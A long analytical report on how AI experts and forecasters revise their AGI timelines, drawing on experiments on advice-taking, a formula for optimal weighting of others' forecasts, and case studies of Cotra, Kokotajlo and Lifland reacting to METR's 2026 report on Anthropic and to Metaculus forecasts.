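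There is already some evidence that the stated updates were unstable. Participants answered the METR question twice with slightly different wording, first in about ten minutes and later in about an hour. The median concerned participant expected to put the risk at 20% after a "yes" in the quick version and at 25% in the longer one. The skeptics' median rose from 0.25% to 1%. Some of the change may be due to the wording, or to participants revising their estimates of overall risk in between. But if people's predictions of their own reactions can change this much in a few weeks, those predictions may not hold for seven years.

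They didn't always agree on the direction either. Ten of the 22 said that a year of more than 15% economic growth by 2070 would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerous power, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it. Predicting how an expert would react to such growth therefore requires knowing which of these she believes.

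### Different worldviews or a hard-to-persuade sample

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the disagreement reflects deeper differences in worldview. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that many species died out after a more intelligent one arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust long theoretical arguments, while the skeptics wanted demonstrations.

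Readers of the institute's summary questioned whether this last difference would hold on topics other than AI. One noted that the concerned group might trust such arguments only about AI, which could be special pleading. Another thought the difference came from the positions themselves, because anyone predicting a break with history must explain why it will happen, while a skeptic can point to the record.

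Another objection is that the organisers chose people who were unlikely to move. The skeptics had already spent months in the tournament and still put the risk below 1%, so anyone the arguments had already persuaded would not have qualified. One participant pointed out in the discussion that failing to convince such people is very different evidence from failing to convince randomly chosen superforecasters. One of the two domain experts among the skeptics replied that the result was still informative, since the skeptics could have found holes in their thinking and raised their estimates by a few points. This is fair, but with 11 people on each side and no control group, the study could have detected only a large effect of the discussions. The small sample also makes most of the ranking of cruxes unreliable.

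The choice of participants explains less about the updates they predicted for themselves. A skeptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't coherently expect to move much on average, and can give at most a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or higher. But she can expect to move a great deal after something she considers very unlikely. If she gives a 1% chance of METR finding all three abilities, her estimate after a "yes" could coherently be as high as 10%. Although this question was most often a pair's best crux, the median skeptic predicted an estimate of only 1% after a "yes", compared with 25% for the median concerned participant.

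## Experiments on how experts use other people's forecasts

Participants in the adversarial collaboration had to guess how they would react to other people's conclusions. Psychologists can observe such reactions directly by asking for an estimate, showing the person someone else's, and then asking again. Their studies cover subjects from Brexit to school enrolment, but not AI timelines, and many participants are members of the public. But the researchers recorded participants' first estimates and controlled what advice participants saw, which rarely happens when AI experts revise their forecasts.

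### National-security professionals and a forecasting crowd

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports the experiment most like showing an AI expert a platform's forecast. It compared 70 US national-security professionals with 301 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants estimated a person's weight from a photograph and gave probabilities for one business event and two geopolitical ones, then saw advice and answered again. More accurate forecasts earned more raffle entries.

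For the three events, the advice was an average forecast from Good Judgment Open, a tournament in which thousands of people forecast world events. Some participants read that the number came from the tournament's forecasters, and others read that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because taking an average is a simple algorithm.

The online workers gave more weight to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave it little weight whether or not they thought so. Their weight of advice, meaning how far they moved from their initial estimate toward the advice as a share of the distance between the two, was below the 30% typical of such experiments. The two groups' weights differed by about 0.6 standard deviations, or roughly 20 percentage points if weights varied as much as in the paper's other experiments.

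Expertise may not explain all of this gap. The 70 professionals included 67 men and were on average seven years older than the online workers. Logg and colleagues acknowledge that the groups probably differed in many ways. They also cite an earlier study in which experienced attorneys gave less weight than law students to a second opinion about jury verdicts, so the pattern isn't unique to national security.

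### What ignoring the crowd cost

Logg and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which here runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

| Event | Crowd's forecast | Outcome | Crowd's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | No (76,230) | 0.08 |
| A North American country, the EU or an EU member imposes sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 |
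| The UK invokes Article 50, starting its exit from the EU, before July 2017 | 54% | Yes, on 29 March | 0.42 |

The professionals and the online workers were about equally accurate when the advice came from "forecasters", but the online workers were more accurate when it came from "an algorithm". Logg and colleagues attribute the online workers' advantage to the professionals' heavy discounting of the advice.

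The evidence that ignoring the crowd made the professionals less accurate is thin. It depends on three events, and the difference between the two labels was only just significant (p = 0.042). The crowd's average score was 0.68, worse than saying 50% every time. If the sanctions had come three days later, its average would have been 0.18, and ignoring it would probably have appeared to reduce accuracy much more. The experiment is stronger evidence that the professionals gave the crowd little weight than that doing so was a mistake.

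### Asking people whom they trust

AI experts' answers about whether they trust forecasting platforms might not predict what they do with the platforms' forecasts, though asking them would be easier than running an experiment. In two studies reported in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) found that people's preference for one kind of advice did not predict whether or how they used it.

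*Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022) describes a similar mismatch in three earlier studies. The advice was always based on the combined judgment of a crowd, but participants were told it came from human experts, an algorithm or a mixture of the two. They said they preferred the mixture, yet the stated source made no difference to how they updated. They revised their forecasts only about half the time, although the advice would have improved their accuracy on average.

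That last result matters for anyone predicting how a particular expert will react. Suppose her median for AGI is 2045 and she is about to see a platform's 2033. With a typical weight of 0.3, the obvious prediction is that she will move to about 2041. But if half of experts in her position don't move at all, the others must have an average weight of 0.6, which would take them to about 2038. A good forecaster would therefore put half the probability on 2045 and most of the rest around 2038, with little on 2041. (The 0.3 and the one half come from different studies, so this is only an illustration.)

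Researchers have misjudged how people react to advice. Logg and colleagues described one of their experiments to 199 active researchers and asked them to predict the result. Despite knowing the literature on advice, the researchers expected people to rely more on advice from a person than from an algorithm, but people relied more on the algorithm's advice.

Participants in some studies gave advice more weight than Logg's professionals did. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants gave an average weight of 0.41 to advice from a personal AI and 0.44 to advice from a human expert. When they saw recommendations from two AI systems together, they kept about a third of the weight on their own first forecast. Final forecasts were more accurate on average than first forecasts in every part of the experiment. The averages for single advisers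 exclude cases where the advice was within five units of the first forecast, because the measure is unstable there.

### Officials and researchers shown study results

Experts may treat research findings differently from other people's opinions. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) surveyed 400 policymakers, development practitioners and researchers, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a hypothetical programme on school enrolment, then saw results from two hypothetical studies and gave new probabilities. This produced 753 pairs of priors and posteriors.

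The weights people gave the new results clustered around 0 and 1. Only 55% fell between those values, partly because some participants may have misused the sliders or misread the task. People who said they were very familiar with studies of a programme typically updated less. In some analyses, practitioners and researchers also updated less than online workers, by about 0.15. Policymakers updated about as much as the online workers, although they started out more certain and less knowledgeable about the programmes than the researchers.

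Participants also gave more weight to good news. In one analysis, the weight was 0.17 higher for better-than-expected results than for worse-than-expected ones, though the difference was smaller and not significant when Vivalt and Coville kept only weights between 0 and 1. For AI timelines, it isn't obvious what counts as good news, because an early date might please someone who hopes AI will cure diseases and alarm someone who fears losing control of it.

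Participants paid too little attention to how precise the results were. Given their own stated uncertainty, the typical participant moved too far, whereas Logg and colleagues conclude that their professionals moved too little. Vivalt and Coville estimate that after six studies, someone with these biases would expect the programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval 2.2 points wide. An ideal reasoner with the same prior would expect 4.1 points, with an interval 3.2 points wide.

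One reason for the contrast may be that the programme was hypothetical, so participants, unlike AI researchers with published timelines, had no position to defend. Participants also saw measurements, whereas a platform's AGI forecast summarises opinions. Still, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2020), in *How Research Affects Policy*, found that Brazilian mayors and other municipal officials would pay to learn the results of real evaluations and updated their beliefs when they learned them, so officials' willingness to update isn't limited to hypothetical programmes.

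Neglecting precision could affect how experts use a platform. An expert who looks only at the median would react the same way whether half of the platform's probability lies in an eight-year range or a thirty-year range. In a separate test, Vivalt and Coville found that people responded better to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals. For AGI forecasts, showing the number of forecasters could mislead, because 1,900 forecasters who have read the same articles are not 1,900 independent observations.

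Members of the public do seem to notice how precise a forecast is. *State-Dependent Sticky Expectations* (Eva, Lamla and Pfajfar, 2025) reports two randomised trials in the US and Germany in which households saw professionals' inflation forecasts. Households were more likely to revise their own expectations when the forecast seemed more precise, but precision had much less effect on the size of their revisions.

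### When moving halfway is best

To know whether experts move too little, we need to know how far they should move. Suppose an expert's estimate of the year AGI arrives has an error e, and the platform's has an error a. Neither tends to be systematically early or late. If she gives the platform a weight of w, her new error is (1 − w)e + wa. Write σₑ² and σₐ² for the variances of the two errors, and c for their covariance, which measures how far they err together. Her expected squared error is smallest when

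w = (σₑ² − c)/(σₑ² + σₐ² − 2c)

Here are some examples, with errors given as standard deviations in years:

| Situation | Expert's error | Platform's error | Covariance | Best weight | Error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, unrelated errors | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 7.1 |
| Equally accurate, partly shared errors | 10 | 10 | 50 | 0.5 | 8.7 |
| Platform half as accurate, unrelated errors | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.2 | 8.9 |
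| Platform has only half of the expert's evidence | 7.1 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 7.1 |
| Platform has the expert's view plus equally good new evidence | 10 | 7.1 | 50 | 1 | 7.1 |

When the expert and the platform are equally accurate, the expert does best to move halfway to the platform's forecast, a weight of 0.5. This holds even if they share some errors, though the advice is then less useful. If the platform is half as accurate as the expert, moving halfway would be worse than ignoring it, because it would raise the expert's error from 10 years to 11.2.

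In the fourth row, public evidence points to 2035 and the expert's unpublished results point to 2045. She finds them equally reliable, so she says 2040. The platform's users have only the public evidence, so they say 2035. If she moved halfway to their forecast, to 2037.5, she would be giving three quarters of the weight to the public evidence, which she had already counted. Her error would rise from 7.1 years to 7.9.

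In the last row, the users have read her forecast of 2040 and found equally good evidence of their own that points to 2030, so they average the two and forecast 2035. She should adopt 2035 outright, because it already includes her view. Copying by the crowd is therefore not always a reason to discount its forecast. If the users had copied her 2040 and added only random error, the best weight for her to give their forecast would be 0.

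To use these weights, a person would have to judge each case separately. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesizes that people instead give an algorithm's prediction the same weight whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. An expert who always used a weight of 0.3 would move too little in three of the five examples above and too far in the other two.

### Why people give advice too little weight

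In an experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues compared the weight people gave to others' estimates with the weight they should have given. Participants made a visual estimate, then saw either one randomly chosen person's estimate or an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people. They gave the single person's estimate a weight of 0.24, when 0.5 would have been best. They gave the algorithm's estimate 0.34, when it should have had nearly all the weight. Participants did take the number of people behind an estimate into account, but far too little.

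Yaniv's explanation, that people can see their own reasons but not the adviser's, would account for discounting even when the adviser is equally good, and would be a reason for platforms to publish their users' reasoning. But it can't explain why the weight people give a number depends on where they think it came from. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, participants saw the same number, without reasons, and gave it a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. And in the 2022 tournament, participants read each other's reasons for months and still hardly converged.

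Another explanation is that people overrate their own accuracy. Logg and colleagues found that participants were more confident in their own estimates than in a fellow participant's, which can't be justified for participants in general. This can greatly reduce the weight of advice even if people calculate the rest correctly. Suppose an expert and a platform both have typical errors of 10 years, but the expert believes hers is 5. She would give the platform's forecast a weight of 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2, when the best weight is 0.5.

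Experts may also discount advice because they already know what it is based on. Vivalt and Coville found that people familiar with a programme updated less, which fits this explanation, and those people may have been right to do so. The explanation is less convincing for Logg's professionals. They might have known more than the crowd about cyber sanctions, but they had no inside knowledge about the weight of a stranger in a photograph. If this were the only reason for discounting advice, they should have discounted the geopolitical forecasts and taken the advice about the stranger's weight. We can't tell from their overall average whether they did.

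Researchers could separate these explanations by also asking each expert, before showing her the platform's forecast, how large she thinks her own error and the platform's are, and how much of the platform's evidence she has already seen. If she gives the forecast little weight, but as much as her answers imply, researchers would still need to find out whether those answers are right. If she gives it less weight than her answers imply, some other factor is reducing how much she updates.

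Concern for her reputation could affect whether an expert revises her forecast. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) is a theoretical paper about two experts who each forecast twice and want to appear competent. Learning that a peer agreed with her first forecast can persuade an expert to stick to it, even when her later evidence points the other way. Similarly, an AI researcher who forecasts 2035 and sees a similar forecast on a platform might then dismiss a surprising result that would otherwise have led her to revise. A platform's forecast could therefore affect an expert's timeline by preventing a revision, and a measure of movement towards advice would miss this effect.

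### Closer to AI timelines

Studies of AI experts are closer to this report's subject, but their designs are further from the ideal. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, AI experts rated their agreement with statements before and after a short reading. None of the readings changed their views significantly. But the experts saw arguments rather than forecasts, so this doesn't show how they would react to a platform's forecast.

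Delphi studies come closer, because experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI, conducted between 2014 and 2024. They list expert dropout among the method's usual limitations, and the 2022 tournament had the same problem. Even without dropout, organisers would need a control group to know how the summary had changed experts' answers.

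The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could provide an experiment on how experts use other people's forecasts. The institute has asked its members twice, about nine months apart, where AI will rank by 2040 on a scale of technological importance, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This narrowed the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.17.

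The institute publishes the panel's results, so the superforecasters may have updated on the experts' forecasts, but they may equally have been reacting to new AI systems. A simple randomised version would show half of the panel a platform's AGI forecast before asking everyone for their own again. The institute matched 264 experts and superforecasters across the two surveys. Splitting that many people into two equal groups would reliably detect an average weight of about 0.12 if weights varied as they did in Logg's experiments, with a standard deviation of about 0.35.

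Even with such a study, nobody could soon check whether experts should have updated more. The lack of feedback also makes it harder to predict what experts will do. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* reviews earlier work in which people preferred algorithms' forecasts to human ones until they saw the outcomes, and then preferred the human ones. But studies of time series, in which people extend a trend from past values, found the opposite. Forecasting AGI involves both extending trends and judging how much they matter, so it is unclear which result applies.

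Overconfidence probably also lasts longer without feedback. An AI researcher can compare her record with the crowd's on benchmark forecasts, as Steinhardt did, but not on forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

Platform users read experts' interviews and surveys, so when an expert looks at the platform's forecast, it may partly repeat her own. If the users' comments mostly cite her own interview and others she has read, she has little reason to change her forecast. If they also cite a good argument or a result she had missed, she should probably change it more than the professionals in Logg's experiment changed theirs.

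## What experts cite when they revise their timelines

Some AI experts who publicly revise their timelines publish the old date, the new date and their reasons for the change. These accounts concern real AI timelines, but nobody controls what the experts see before they revise. An expert's stated reasons also don't prove what changed her mind, because she can overlook an influence or cite one that made little difference.

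Three experts have left unusually full records. Ajeya Cotra published an influential forecasting model in 2020 while working at Open Philanthropy. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Their dates refer to several milestones:

- Transformative AI would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.
- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
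- A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that such a company would rather rely on entirely than employ the best human researchers without AI.
- AGI, in the AI Futures Project's forecasts, is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Expert and date of revision | Milestone | Old median | New median | Main reasons given | Platform forecast among them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
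| Cotra, August 2022 | Transformative AI | 2050 | 2040 | Lower bar for "transformative", less training needed, cheaper computing, fast progress | Only as forecasts that progress had beaten |
| Lifland, July 2025 | AGI | 2031 | 2033 | Corrections to his team's model | No |
| Kokotajlo, late 2025 | Automated Coder | 2028 (for AGI) | Late 2029 | New forecasting model | No |
| Lifland, late 2025 | Automated Coder | 2030 (for a slightly better coder) | Early 2032 | New forecasting model | No |
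| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Faster trend, new AI systems, lower requirement | No |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | Faster trend, new AI systems | No |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic | No |
| Lifland, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2030 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic | No |

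The new dates both men gave in late 2025 were for an easier milestone than their earlier dates, so they lengthened their timelines by more than the difference between the dates.

### Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040

Cotra's 2020 model estimated when someone could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. It gave about a 46% chance by 2050, which was also her overall median. By August 2022 her median was 2040, and her probability for 2036 had risen from 15% to 35%. In odds, that is an increase by a factor of

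(0.35/0.65)/(0.15/0.85) ≈ 3

Her first reason, in rough order of importance, was that she had lowered the bar for "transformative". She had been picturing an AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most of machine-learning research would be enough, because faster AI research would soon deliver the rest. If human researchers would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, a tenfold speedup from AI would cut that to one year. The shift from 2050 to 2040 therefore partly reflects a change in the milestone being forecast.

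The last reason was that she had underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5), how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. A careful outsider could have predicted this part of the revision by checking her figures. Knowing what her colleagues were telling her would have helped to predict the lower bar, since she thanked Paul Christiano, the researcher Carl Shulman and others for discussing it with her.

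She wrote that she would probably have deferred to superforecasters on when AI would reach particular near-term milestones. But progress on some benchmarks, including the two that had surprised Steinhardt, was notably faster than forecasters had predicted, so she shortened her timeline somewhat. The weight of advice can't measure this influence, because she was reacting to the forecasters' error. One reader argued that she shouldn't have inferred much from the fast progress, because researchers had achieved it with fairly simple methods and a great deal of computing power, and replacing the researchers with AI wouldn't make the computers run any faster.

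Hadshar ran Cotra's model with the 2022 tournament's superforecaster medians for computing prices, spending on the largest training run and efficiency gains in place of Cotra's own estimates. The model then gave a 35% chance of reaching its milestone by 2070 and 60% by 2100, with a median around 2088. Cotra reviewed Hadshar's post, but her known revisions have all been toward earlier dates. In a later comment, she gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a median of 2031 or 2032 for a weaker milestone than the one in her 2020 model.

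She had some reason not to follow the superforecasters, because recent estimates of computing costs suggested some of their figures were already wrong by 2023. She had been more open to specialists. In 2020 she called her hardware estimates "unusually unstable" and expected that a hardware expert could easily change her mind.

Another forecaster recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each input to what he thought was right, and getting a median of about 2030. His inputs, Cotra's and the superforecasters' produced three dates from the same model, spread over nearly six decades. A critic asked why he didn't admit that he had started with an intuition and then looked for inputs to match. He replied that working with the model had changed his intuition. Nobody else can check this, and the same doubt applies to any expert who cites a model as the reason for a revision.

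Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that most of Cotra's disputed assumptions have held up, but that a date around the 2050s is no longer plausible. Someone who saw those assumptions hold up could easily have expected her to keep her date.

### A faster trend and a lower requirement

The AI Futures team has revised its timelines in both directions. Lifland lengthened his AGI median by two years in July 2025 after the team corrected its model. Around then, an outside critic pointed out mistakes in the team's work and persuaded it to drop one argument for accelerating progress. This is a fairly clear case of experts changing their work in response to someone else's reasoning.

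By the end of 2025 they had a new model and later dates. News coverage followed, including a *Guardian* article whose headline said that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that such articles contained substantial errors and asks readers not to assume that they reflect its authors' beliefs. Anyone who checked a prediction of Kokotajlo's timeline against press reports could therefore have checked it against a view he didn't hold.

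Three months later the dates moved earlier again. The reasons given in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mostly concern METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's new estimate was 4.5 months.

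Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need at 80% reliability from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Even a perfect forecast of METR's next measurements would have missed this part of his revision. Going from one year to three takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, or just over six months at his new rate. His median moved by about a year and a half, so this judgment could explain roughly a third of the change. The share would be smaller if the doublings speed up, which his model allows.

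METR's trend had supported longer timelines a year earlier. In its 2025 revision, Redwood Research extrapolated a doubling time of 170 days and found that AI systems would need about four more years to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability. That is about 8.6 doublings, which would take just under three years if each took four months. Small changes in the measured trend can therefore move an expert's date by a year or more, and an expert who follows the trend will seem inconsistent even if her reasoning stays the same.

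The authors also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automation even sooner than they did. They argued that if nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, this would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must count in its favour. This argument is sound, but the evidence is weak because a large company will nearly always employ some optimists.

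*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines. In it, Kokotajlo explains how other people's opinions changed one of his numbers, which experts rarely do. He was estimating "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. He put it at 2 and expected it to be about 20 when an Automated Coder arrived. He assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. It would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings.

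Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo chose 5 months because he was "partly deferring" to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought it was longer. In this simple model, an Automated Coder would be 15 months away with a doubling time of 3.5 months and 21 months away with 5, so deferring to them added about six months to his forecast.

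### One report, several revisions

The main cause of the November 2026 revisions was a report on the pace of AI development at Anthropic, which METR published on 5 November. METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as in the past, that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They also gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

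Lifland and his co-authors estimate that AI contributed a factor of 1.7 to the speed-up. This is consistent with attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. The same calculation for the ends of METR's range gives 1.3^0.8 ≈ 1.2 and 3^0.8 ≈ 2.4. At the low end, AI would speed up progress by about a fifth, which would be a much weaker reason to bring a date forward by three years, as Lifland did.

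Readers couldn't check the estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. One sceptic wrote that the report "is missing too much". Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

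Experts were therefore willing to shift their timelines by years based on a conclusion whose evidence they could only partly inspect. The professionals in Logg's experiment were much more reluctant to follow a crowd. The difference is most likely because METR's researchers had seen things inside Anthropic that other forecasters had not.

Several other prominent people issued alarming forecasts in the same weeks. Christiano, by then on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Cotra, who had moved to METR, wrote that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, though that is not a new median forecast. Mother Jones notes that this remains a small community. Treating each person's revision as a separate reason to worry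 would count METR's report several times, because the revisions share it as a source.

Others resisted the new dates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam points to data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that real research is messier than benchmark tasks. He also finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. He used little data from Anthropic because the company hadn't released comparable figures, so he and METR were describing different companies and both could be right.

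In August, a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog had asked whether Lifland and Kokotajlo were mostly failing to persuade each other. The question was fair, because they shared a team, a model and much of their evidence, yet in April their medians for an Automated Coder were two years apart, almost as far as before. In November both gave 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. An outside report had brought their forecasts together, which working side by side had not done. Part of the convergence is automatic, though, because two people who disagree about how long the remaining progress will take will disagree by fewer years as the milestone gets closer.

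### Whom experts defer to

Cotra, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Steinhardt all deferred to others on inputs or on questions they knew less about, but formed their own views of the final date. Cotra was prepared to follow superforecasters on near-term questions and hardware specialists on prices. Kokotajlo followed two colleagues on a growth rate, and he and Lifland both gave METR's conclusion a lot of weight. Steinhardt used Metaculus's forecasts for the years he hadn't studied.

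The experts say little about whether to follow a platform's AGI date, but their posts suggest reasons they might not. They have information that most platform users lack, such as Greenblatt's private estimate of uplift. They also forecast milestones that no platform question matches exactly, and the platform's forecast may partly reflect their own.

People who look to insiders give similar reasons. One forum commenter moved his timeline to 2027 or 2028 after reading posts by employees of OpenAI and xAI, because they had inside information and he was inclined to trust them. But insiders can be biased in the same direction. According to AI Futures, Anthropic's employees probably overestimated how much AI was speeding them up.

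Cotra's account of her own biases contains the best argument for consulting forecasts from outside one's own circle. Most people around her expected AI soon, and for two years she constantly heard that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short. She thought most economists and machine-learning researchers would have said the opposite, and admitted that she was less curious about their objections than she should have been. A superforecaster panel, or a platform whose users didn't come from her circle, would have given her an outside view. Seeking one fits Lewis's case for deferring to an idealised consensus.

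### Metaculus over the same months

Metaculus's two AGI questions moved in opposite directions around the time of the April revisions:

| Question | Median in November 2025 | Median in July 2026 | Wait until the median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | November 2027 | August 2028 | 24 months, then 25 |
| First general AI system | June 2033 | October 2032 | 91 months, then 75 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland can appear to follow the platform if one cites the second question, or to ignore it if one cites the first. Another reading from 2026 put the medians at September 2027 and November 2030, so anyone free to choose the question and month can find a platform movement that matches almost any expert's revision.

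The nine-month delay on the first question may not reflect any news. Suppose forecasters think that weakly general AI has a constant chance of just under 3% of arriving in any month. Their median is then always 24 months away. If it still hasn't arrived after eight months, their median date will be eight months later than before, even though they haven't changed their minds about how fast AI is progressing. The median date for the second question moved earlier, which is better evidence that forecasters had become more optimistic about progress.

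The experts and the platform were also answering different questions. An Automated Coder could exist before any system passes Metaculus's tests, or a system could pass them while a company still needed its engineers. AI Futures decided in August 2026 that its dates would assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Metaculus asks when the system will actually arrive, so its users have to allow for regulation and pauses. If an expert and a platform's users agree about the technology but the users expect a long pause, their dates will differ, and the expert would be wrong to move towards the platform's date.

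Even with matching questions, the timing of revisions wouldn't show who influenced whom. Experts and platform users learn about new AI systems and METR's measurements at about the same time, and each group can read the other's forecasts. A better test would use changes in the Community Prediction that are unrelated to AI, such as a drop caused by several forecasters withdrawing. If experts who check the platform regularly moved their dates after such changes, and other experts didn't, the platform would be the likely cause.

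### Surveys and panels

Groups of experts have shortened their timelines too. In successive surveys by AI Impacts, a research group, the median date by which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people went from 2060 to 2047 and then to 2042. Different people answered each time, so some of the change could reflect who replied. Zhang and colleagues found a 39% difference in timelines between researchers who had studied in Asia and those who had studied in North America. Given that difference, if the share who had studied in Asia rose by 20 percentage points and the North American share fell by the same amount, a typical wait of 40 years would shrink by about four. A change in the mix of respondents might explain a few years of the 18-year shift, but probably not most of it.

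The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is better for this purpose because many of the same people answered both of its surveys about AI's importance by 2040. Its members can also look up the published results of the first survey before answering the second, though it is unknown how many did. Both groups' averages rose, the superforecasters' by more. If each group had been reacting only to the other's earlier average, their weights of advice would be

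Superforecasters: (7.89 − 7.50)/(7.86 − 7.50) ≈ 1.1

Experts: (8.06 − 7.86)/(7.50 − 7.86) ≈ −0.6

The first figure, 1.1, is poor evidence that the superforecasters deferred to anyone, even though it looks like complete deference to the experts. The second figure is negative because the experts moved away from the superforecasters, so something other than the superforecasters' advice must have moved the experts. The most likely cause is a year of AI progress, which the superforecasters had also seen and which could have moved them too.

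### Could anyone have predicted the revisions?

In a 2023 essay on predictable updating, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that people can often foresee how they will react to advanced AI. The essay is about the risk from AI, not its timing. Someone may accept in the abstract that powerful systems are coming but feel little concern until she sees one. Carlsmith argued that if she knows seeing one will make her more worried, she should be more worried already.

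The same reasoning applies to the probability of AGI by a given date. Suppose an expert says there is a 20% chance of AGI before 2035. She is 70% sure that next year's models will do most software engineering unaided, and she knows that she will say 35% if they do. Her probability today should then be at least 0.70 × 35% = 24.5%, even if she would say 0% if they don't. An observer who had asked her for these numbers could predict that her estimate would probably rise.

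Cotra suspected something like this in herself, noting that a bigger revision would make her earlier reasoning look worse, which gave her an incentive to move slowly. Her numbers alone don't prove it. A coherent forecaster at 15% can have up to a 43% chance (15/35) of reaching 35% at some point, so her first revision was unremarkable. Her later comment is stronger evidence, since her 2020 model had given about 5% for 2028 and she now gave 25%. A coherent forecaster has at most about a one in five chance of a fivefold rise like that, though the change of milestone accounts for some of the rise.

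A published timeline also implies what its author should believe later if transformative AI hasn't arrived, and readers can compare this with what they think the author would say. Cotra's 2022 forecast gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and 60% by 2050. If it hadn't arrived by 2040, her probability for the following decade should therefore be (0.60 − 0.50)/0.50 = 20%. One reader said he would give a much higher number in that situation. Cotra replied that by the 2040s companies would find it hard to keep increasing their spending on training, so the yearly probability should fall, though she wasn't sure the figures worked out exactly.

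Kokotajlo's revisions are harder to call predictable. His timeline lengthened during 2025 and shortened in 2026, so anyone who had expected the first trend to continue would have been wrong. The largest shortening came after progress sped up in a way that, according to the blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Kokotajlo had given a chance of only about 4%. A coherent forecaster can move a long way after such a surprise. Suppose he had given 25% to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, and the surprise took him to 60%. If it hadn't happened, his estimate would have had to fall only to

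(0.25 − 0.04 × 0.60)/0.96 ≈ 23.5%

On that view, the November revision was a large response to something he had good reason not to expect. Zvi disagrees. He thinks the direction was right, but that many people were catching up on updates they should have made earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already said much about their internal pace. He asks what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. If he is right, the 4% was too low, and an observer who took the companies' statements seriously could have predicted the revision months before. But Zvi put a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that others were overreacting, so the observer would still have had to guess how large the revision would be.

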